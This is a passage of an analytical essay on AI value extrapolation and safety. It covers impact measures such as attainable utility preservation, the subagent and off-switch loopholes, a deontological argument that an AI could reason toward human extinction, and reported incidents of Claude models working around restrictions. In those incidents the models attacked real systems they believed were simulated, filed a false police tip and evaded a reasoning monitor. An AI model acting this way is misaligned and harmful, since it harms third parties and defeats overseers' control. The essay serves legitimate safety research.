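| A friend sends a new moral argument, but a hostile AI may have compromised the friend | The AI explains the risk and the user decides | Incautious people get manipulated, and cautious people can no longer discuss philosophy with anyone else |
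| A user wants help becoming more faithful to a religion, cause or morality | This seems fine, perhaps with a warning | People can be wrong about morality and may lock in their mistakes |
| A user fears living in a simulation whose makers will punish disobedience | The user and the AI should try to resolve the threat | An AI that is bad at exotic philosophy won't help much |
| Many AIs merge by averaging their utility functions, and users who can't supply one fall behind | Aligned AIs should find other ways to cooperate | Less cautious parties may merge first and force everyone else to follow |
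| Someone threatens to create vast simulated suffering unless the user hands over most of their resources | Laws might prevent such threats | The laws would be very intrusive, and rogue states might ignore them |

Shah thought most of these cases fell outside his claim, which concerned failures that happen because the AI doesn't know what people value. His examples were an AI that injects its user with heroin because the user will then want more, and an AI that wrongly guesses its user would rather stay on Earth than explore space and makes that choice irreversible. The victim of a threat usually knows which outcome is bad but not how to respond. Shah considered such problems plausible and worth attention, but less important than intent alignment.

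Dai and Shah argued most about persuasion. Dai asked how anyone could train an AI to tell sound philosophy from philosophy optimised to persuade. Shah suggested the AI could point out when an argument was one-sided and offer counterarguments. Dai replied that people can fall for bad counterarguments too, so reading those might not be safe either.

When Dai asked for numbers, Shah gave some that he called "very fake". He guessed that failed alignment was 100 times more likely than AI persuasion to be an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future. He also guessed that a piece of alignment work was 10 times more likely to address the right problem but 10 times harder to produce, which left the overall ratio at about 100. Dai put the ratio of the risks at between 1 and 5. Shah confirmed that, if failed intent alignment carried a 10% risk, his ratio implied a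 risk of about 1 in 1,000 from persuasion.

Part of the gap arises because Shah estimated only the chance of a catastrophe that solving persuasion alone would have prevented. He thought a society coordinated badly enough to fall to persuasion would probably fall to something else anyway. He also said beforehand that if the exercise favoured persuasion, he would distrust the numbers and keep his view, so the numbers are more a record of his judgement than evidence for it.

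Dai pointed out that people who are unsure what they value are easier to threaten. Someone certain that happy lives can make up for suffering could refuse to hand over resources and instead use them to create enough happy people to outweigh the threatened suffering. Shah conceded that full knowledge of human values could help people avoid potentially significant risks in a way that intent alignment does not. This supports Armstrong's interest in values, but people may lack this knowledge themselves, and an AI could not get it simply by asking them.

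### Motives that only need to be close enough

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later gave a different reason to think that partial knowledge might be enough. He thought developers should build AIs that follow instructions safely, rather than AIs that optimise the long-term future, and that this goal leaves more room for error. He was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives, and that such AIs would destroy us. Carlsmith found the strangeness plausible, and he accepted that an AI optimising the long-term future very hard for slightly wrong values would create a world that people would find roughly worthless.

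Carlsmith's argument depends on the difference between caring about outcomes and caring about actions. An AI that wants as few lies as possible in the world might lie now to prevent five lies later. An AI with a rule against lying would refuse to lie now, regardless of how many later lies that would prevent. Carlsmith wanted AIs to treat instructions in this second way, following them now even if that meant someone would switch them off and they could follow none tomorrow.

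Suppose one AI is safe partly because it cares about honesty. Another is the same except that it cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs in some other cases. The difference makes the second AI less predictable, but not necessarily dangerous. Two honest people may also disagree about odd hypothetical cases without either of them being likely to lie in important situations. The danger depends on whether honesty and schmonesty differ in situations the AI actually meets, and whether that difference leads it to try to seize power.

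Carlsmith compared this to recognising cats. An image classifier can identify an unfamiliar photograph of a cat even though its concept of a cat differs from ours. Producing the most catlike image possible is much harder, because it pushes the concept to an extreme where small errors matter. He suggested that a rule against lying works more like the classifier, because it filters out forbidden plans and the AI chooses among the rest on other grounds. He knew of arguments that human values are fragile under extreme optimisation, but he knew of no comparable argument that slightly wrong rules would make an obedient AI catastrophically dangerous.

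This challenges Armstrong's demand for accurate value extrapolation, but it doesn't remove the underlying problem. Carlsmith acknowledged that an AI with long-term aims may look for the nearest harmful plan that its rules fail to forbid. The rules also need the right weight, since the AI will override weak ones and may become too timid to be useful under very strong ones. He even described a case of model splintering, in which an AI that defines lying in terms of one physical theory might adopt a better theory, and its concept of lying would no longer apply to the world in the same way.

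Carlsmith and Armstrong also had different AIs in mind. Carlsmith was most hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose dangerous options people can still restrict and which could help with later alignment research. He thought it would be extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to refuse power. Armstrong's argument concerns an unconfined superintelligence, so it could be right about that system even if Carlsmith's plan works for earlier AIs.

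### Can a moral AI be unsafe?

Armstrong's other claim, that skill in extending values is almost sufficient for alignment, faces a problem from moral philosophy. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) accepted that giving advanced AIs something like human morality is plausibly necessary for safety, but argued against the claim that it is nearly sufficient.

He called an AI morally aligned only if it has plausible moral rules, can apply them to almost any action, and lets them largely guide its behaviour. An AI is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An abusive chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can talk to is safe but not moral. An AI that sacrifices many human test subjects for a greater total benefit might follow a respectable moral theory and still be very unsafe.

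Deontology, the family of theories built around duties and prohibitions, looks safer because it usually includes strong rules against harm, but D'Alessandro showed how an AI could reason from a common deontological view to human extinction. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons to benefit them. Creating a person causes both pain and pleasure. If harm is permissible only when the benefits far outweigh it, and the pleasures of an ordinary life do not outweigh its pains by that much, then having children is wrong. An AI that expected people to use it to settle other galaxies might prefer to painlessly kill about 10<sup>10</sup> people now rather than help create 10<sup>23</sup> or more who would suffer. An AI that refused to kill might still persuade a few powerful leaders to end human reproduction.

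A related argument by the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill implies that people should do almost nothing. Everyday actions slightly change when people conceive children, and therefore which people will exist. Anyone who acts is then partly a cause of everything those people suffer, whereas someone who does nothing only allows suffering to happen. Armstrong had listed the birth of different people among the large effects that nobody minds, but an AI that took this argument seriously would give that effect great weight and might choose NOOP every time.

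Absolute safety rules are hard to add to such an AI. Almost every action has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on all risk would prevent the AI from acting. If the rule bans only actions above some threshold of risk, the AI has no way to choose between two forbidden actions, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone. Byrnes's 1% criteria avoid this problem only as long as doing nothing is acceptable.

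Armstrong could reply that an AI which reasons its way to extinction has extended human values badly. D'Alessandro observed that most people would take it as strong evidence against their moral theory if it condoned extinction, but he did not think anyone could rely on an AI to do the same. Value extrapolation is supposed to make an AI reject such conclusions, but to do so it would have to cover more than moral principles. People also have long-term plans, attachments and perhaps a loyalty to their own species, and D'Alessandro argued that these might justify resisting even a morally exemplary AI. Nobody could be certain that an AI was exemplary, and people can usually reverse a safety measure, whereas they could not reverse their own extinction.

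## The evidence on the points of disagreement

### Limiting harm without learning values

Impact measures are attempts at a formula that keeps an AI's side effects small without any information about what people value. If one succeeded, a safe AI would not need even the modest knowledge of values that Shah granted. Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein worked on an early impact measure, which penalised changes to features of the world. Armstrong's own example of the planets' orbits shows the difficulty, since nobody cares about most physical changes.

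Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, instead measured how far an action changes what the agent could go on to achieve. They reasoned that accidents tend to interfere with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, interferes with every goal that involves vases. An agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will therefore probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if its designers haven't yet worked out what that is.

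In attainable utility preservation (AUP), designers give the agent a main reward function R and a set of auxiliary ones, R₁ to Rₙ, which they can choose at random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. The penalty compares each action with NOOP:

Penalty(s, a) = |Q₁(s, a) − Q₁(s, NOOP)| + … + |Qₙ(s, a) − Qₙ(s, NOOP)|

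The agent then maximises R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s). Scale(s) is the sum of all the Qᵢ(s, NOOP), so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The number λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a factory robot has three auxiliary goals, and after NOOP (doing nothing) it could collect 10, 6 and 4 on them. The scale is then their sum, 20.

| Action | Task reward | Attainable on the three goals | Penalty | Score if λ = 0.5 | Score if λ = 0.1 |
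|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOOP | 0 | 10, 6, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short route that breaks a vase | 1 | 2, 6, 4 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Slower, careful route | 0.9 | 10, 5, 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.895 |
| Taking over the storeroom | 1 | 18, 12, 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

With λ at 0.5, the robot takes the careful route, though nobody specified that vases matter. With λ at 0.1, it breaks the vase. Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In this example, the careful route is the first useful action to appear.

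The last row shows why the penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent can achieve more while it is running than after it is switched off. If the penalty counted only losses, the agent could hide from the people coming to switch it off and incur no penalty.

The 2019 experiments used five gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. The agent earned 1 point for its task, and the researchers deducted 2 points, without showing it the deduction, if it caused a particular side effect. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person and disabled its own off-switch. An AUP agent that could plan nine steps ahead did none of these. In the other two tests, it also avoided putting a rescued vase back in danger and interfering with a moving pallet. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough.

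A simpler AUP agent, which could not plan ahead, still disabled the off-switch. An auxiliary goal might pay 1 point for every step the agent stays on. At the paper's discount rate, disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore only 1, although the real difference is between running indefinitely and shutting down. The planning agent avoided this mistake by comparing the results of disabling the switch and then doing nothing with the results of doing nothing throughout.

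The results show that a penalty can prevent some harms that nobody listed in advance. But the researchers built worlds containing little besides crates, vases and people, so a random goal there is quite likely to involve something that matters. A random goal defined over the whole physical world might mostly concern air currents. Turner and colleagues speculated that when an agent sees only part of its world, a few goals related to the task, such as handling vases, cleaning and using the factory's equipment, would make it cautious. Designers who choose goals like these are already supplying some knowledge of what people care about.

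*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises AUP by allowing any scoring function in place of the Q-values and by adjusting λ while the system runs, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. People still have to choose the scoring functions and define what counts as a violation.

Armstrong objects to AUP mainly because the penalty covers only what the agent itself can achieve, so the agent can evade it by building a subagent. Suppose the robot builds a powerful helper that no penalty restrains, and programs it to take over the storeroom and everything else useful for the task and to keep the robot out. The robot's own figures stay at 10, 6 and 4. Apart from any penalty for building the helper, the robot's score is 1, which is higher than any in the table.

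Designers could try counting the helper's abilities as the robot's own. They would then need to define a helper, and a superintelligence might get the same result through a company it founded or a person it persuaded. The objection shows that this formula can assign almost no impact to an outcome that people would call enormous, though it doesn't prove that every such formula must fail.

In 2026, Armstrong concluded that low-impact AIs can perform only very specific tasks, set up in very specific ways. The evidence is consistent with this conclusion but doesn't establish it, because nobody has tested AUP on anything like the strawberry task, where an AI could build subagents far more easily than a robot on a grid can.

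### Knowing a norm and acting on it

Shah's remark that GPT-3 already contained a great deal of information about human values was about what a model knows. By 2026, companies had begun to run models as agents that browse websites, write programs and operate computers, which provided much more evidence about how models behave.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of misconduct by the company's Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. They also got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to escape the limits of a browsing tool. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It called most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around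 a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Byrnes wanted an AI to stop when in doubt, but these models often failed to stop even at an explicit barrier.

In one case, a model broke a norm that nobody had written into its instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip claiming to remember someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. The website marked the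 tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

Almost anyone given those instructions would have known not to invent evidence about a murder. The model could probably have stated that rule if asked. But the incident alone doesn't show whether the model disregarded the rule or failed to recognize that it applied.

Anthropic had published clearer evidence a month earlier, in an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The assessment mentions that in a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had previously called unethical, so the model knew the norm and acted against it.

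The most serious of the four incidents involved Claude Mythos 5. Its task was to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine, and its instructions wrongly said that it had no internet access. The model uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that this was a simulation.

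Anthropic's researchers tested that explanation by editing the evidence and rerunning the model from points in the middle of the incident. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual results to separate copies of the model without the surrounding context, and those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Mythos 5 could therefore read the evidence correctly, but tended to misread it when a correct reading would have meant abandoning the task.

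This is a problem for Byrnes's proposal that an AI check its whole plan, as the AI understands it, against its concept of following norms. A plan to attack a real company would fail the check, but it would pass if the AI had persuaded itself that the company was imaginary. A second AI might not help either. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced the monitor too.

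Armstrong could call the incident a case of model splintering. Training exercises normally take place in simulations, and this one had spread into the real world, so the concept of an exercise no longer fitted. That explains some of what happened, but a model that keeps attacking after it has acknowledged possible harm needs both a better concept of an exercise and enough concern about the harm to stop. Giving it that concern is part of the problem of aiming an AI, which Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes kept separate from the choice of values. Armstrong recognises the same need when he insists on building extrapolated values into an AI's goals, but he hasn't yet explained how to meet it.

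The norms did have some influence. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, but it went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic also searched about 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and found no others as severe. In a simulated replay of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true of the replay, so the 30% may overstate the danger.

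Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test the model had not trained on. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment research blog describe models that altered records or hid code changes for motives of their own, but also report substantial progress on older tests in which models had resorted to blackmail. Ordinary training can therefore narrow the gap between knowing a norm and following it, without any explicit method of value extrapolation. It is much less clear whether training can close the gap, because Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave this badly.

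### Testing value extrapolation

Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast in 2022 that no theory shows value extrapolation must succeed or must fail, and that finding out how hard it is will mostly take experiments. His company, Aligned AI, began with image recognition, where a familiar failure resembles model splintering on a small scale. A program is trained to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which the wolves always stand on snow. It learns to recognise pale backgrounds, so it labels a husky on snow a wolf.

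The company's first benchmark used pictures of faces. Every smiling face had the word "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face had the word "sad", so a program could sort them by expression or by text and get the same score. The program then received unlabelled pictures in which the word did not match the expression. It had to detect the mismatch and produce more than one candidate rule, so that a person could pick the intended one.

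A simpler task shows why producing the candidates is hard. Each image contains two handwritten digits, one above the other, which are either both zeros, labelled "zero", or both ones, labelled "one". People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit. A program could use hundreds, since any curve of either zero is enough to separate the two groups. If it later sees a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between upper and lower digits. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, the useful distinction is between halves. Armstrong concluded that an AI can use unlabelled data to find which features no longer vary together, without anyone listing them beforehand.

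Aligned AI's algorithm for this kind of problem is called ACE. In an old story about machine learning, a program trained to spot tanks had only learned to spot cloudy days, because all the tank photographs were taken on one. Armstrong reported that ACE succeeded on a version of this problem, separating "dark picture" from "picture with a tank". He admitted that a modern image model could probably pass such tests just by having seen enough tanks in varied weather, which would not demonstrate skill in handling new situations.

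These experiments show that a program can perform part of the skill by detecting that a concept has split and listing ways to extend it. But in the faces test, a person still chooses between the candidates, and the choice is easy because everyone knows that the face, not the caption, shows happiness. The cases of the teddies and the imperfect mind copies have no such obvious answer. The image tests are therefore better evidence for a system that notices novelty and asks a good question, which is close to what Shah wanted, than for one that extends human values by itself.

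In 2026, Armstrong informally tested the language model Claude Fable 5 with a disguised version of an old anecdote, in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes refutes him by holding up a plucked chicken. In Armstrong's version, Diogenes grips a small pale fellow by the neck and argues that the fellow is too stupid to be human. The model answered that the fellow was clearly human. It noted the resemblance to the anecdote and recommended using a chicken next time, but did not raise the possibility that the fellow was a chicken.

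Armstrong took this as a sign that language models reason well about the concepts in a description but don't question whether the description fits. One prompt is weak evidence, especially since he conceded that people given the same description would probably also conclude that the fellow was human. A commenter pointed out that Diogenes's audience could see the bird, and estimated that the phrase "a featherless biped" gives a language model about 83 bits of information, while a glance at a picture gives a person far more than 17,000. Armstrong replied that software for describing scenes might fix this example but would fail on another.

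Another commenter thought language models should already extend values roughly as people do, because they learn from an enormous record of human behaviour. On this view, a model would become uncertain in a situation no society has faced, as people would, unless later training spoiled what it had learned. It would also inherit human weaknesses, such as caring more about having a good reputation than about deserving one. This fits a finding that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. If the commenter is right, developers may get human-like value extrapolation with little extra work, but also a human-like skill at making excuses, which would be far more dangerous in a superintelligence.

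Armstrong claims more broadly that language models lack strong generalisation, his term for the mix of abilities that lets people plan and act in new situations without losing track of what is going on. He thinks the models recombine material they have been given, and engineers add data and guide rails wherever the models fail. In 2026 he wrote that AI still feels on the verge of general human-level ability, as it did in 2022.

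The mathematics of 2026 makes it hard to accept as a general claim that AI models only recombine what they have seen. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October OpenAI had posted manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, then withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math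 from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. No training data contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If Claude was only recombining what it had seen, then recombination can produce a result that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years.

Armstrong has a better reply in the case of values. He argues that engineers can usually get an AI to solve a problem once they have turned it into a measurable objective, and a proof is an ideal objective because a computer can check it. Nothing comparable can check whether an AI has correctly extended the idea of suffering to a new kind of mind. One commenter thought people exaggerate how much worse language models are than humans at generalising, but still insisted that skill at tasks doesn't automatically bring skill with values. Armstrong strongly agreed and called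 this the problem to solve. In the Mythos 5 incident, for example, the model showed great ingenuity in getting its package onto real systems but very poor judgement about whether to do so.

Armstrong proposes testing his own programme with public benchmarks that limit the information and methods an algorithm may use, so that it can't pass by having seen enough similar cases. These limits are sensible, but they could also let him dismiss any success by a language model as a product of its training data. To avoid that, he would have to say in advance what result would change his mind. Morally underdefined situations are even harder to test, because there is no agreed answer to mark the AI against. A benchmark could check whether the AI notices that the situation is new, describes it fairly and avoids extensions that nearly everyone would reject.
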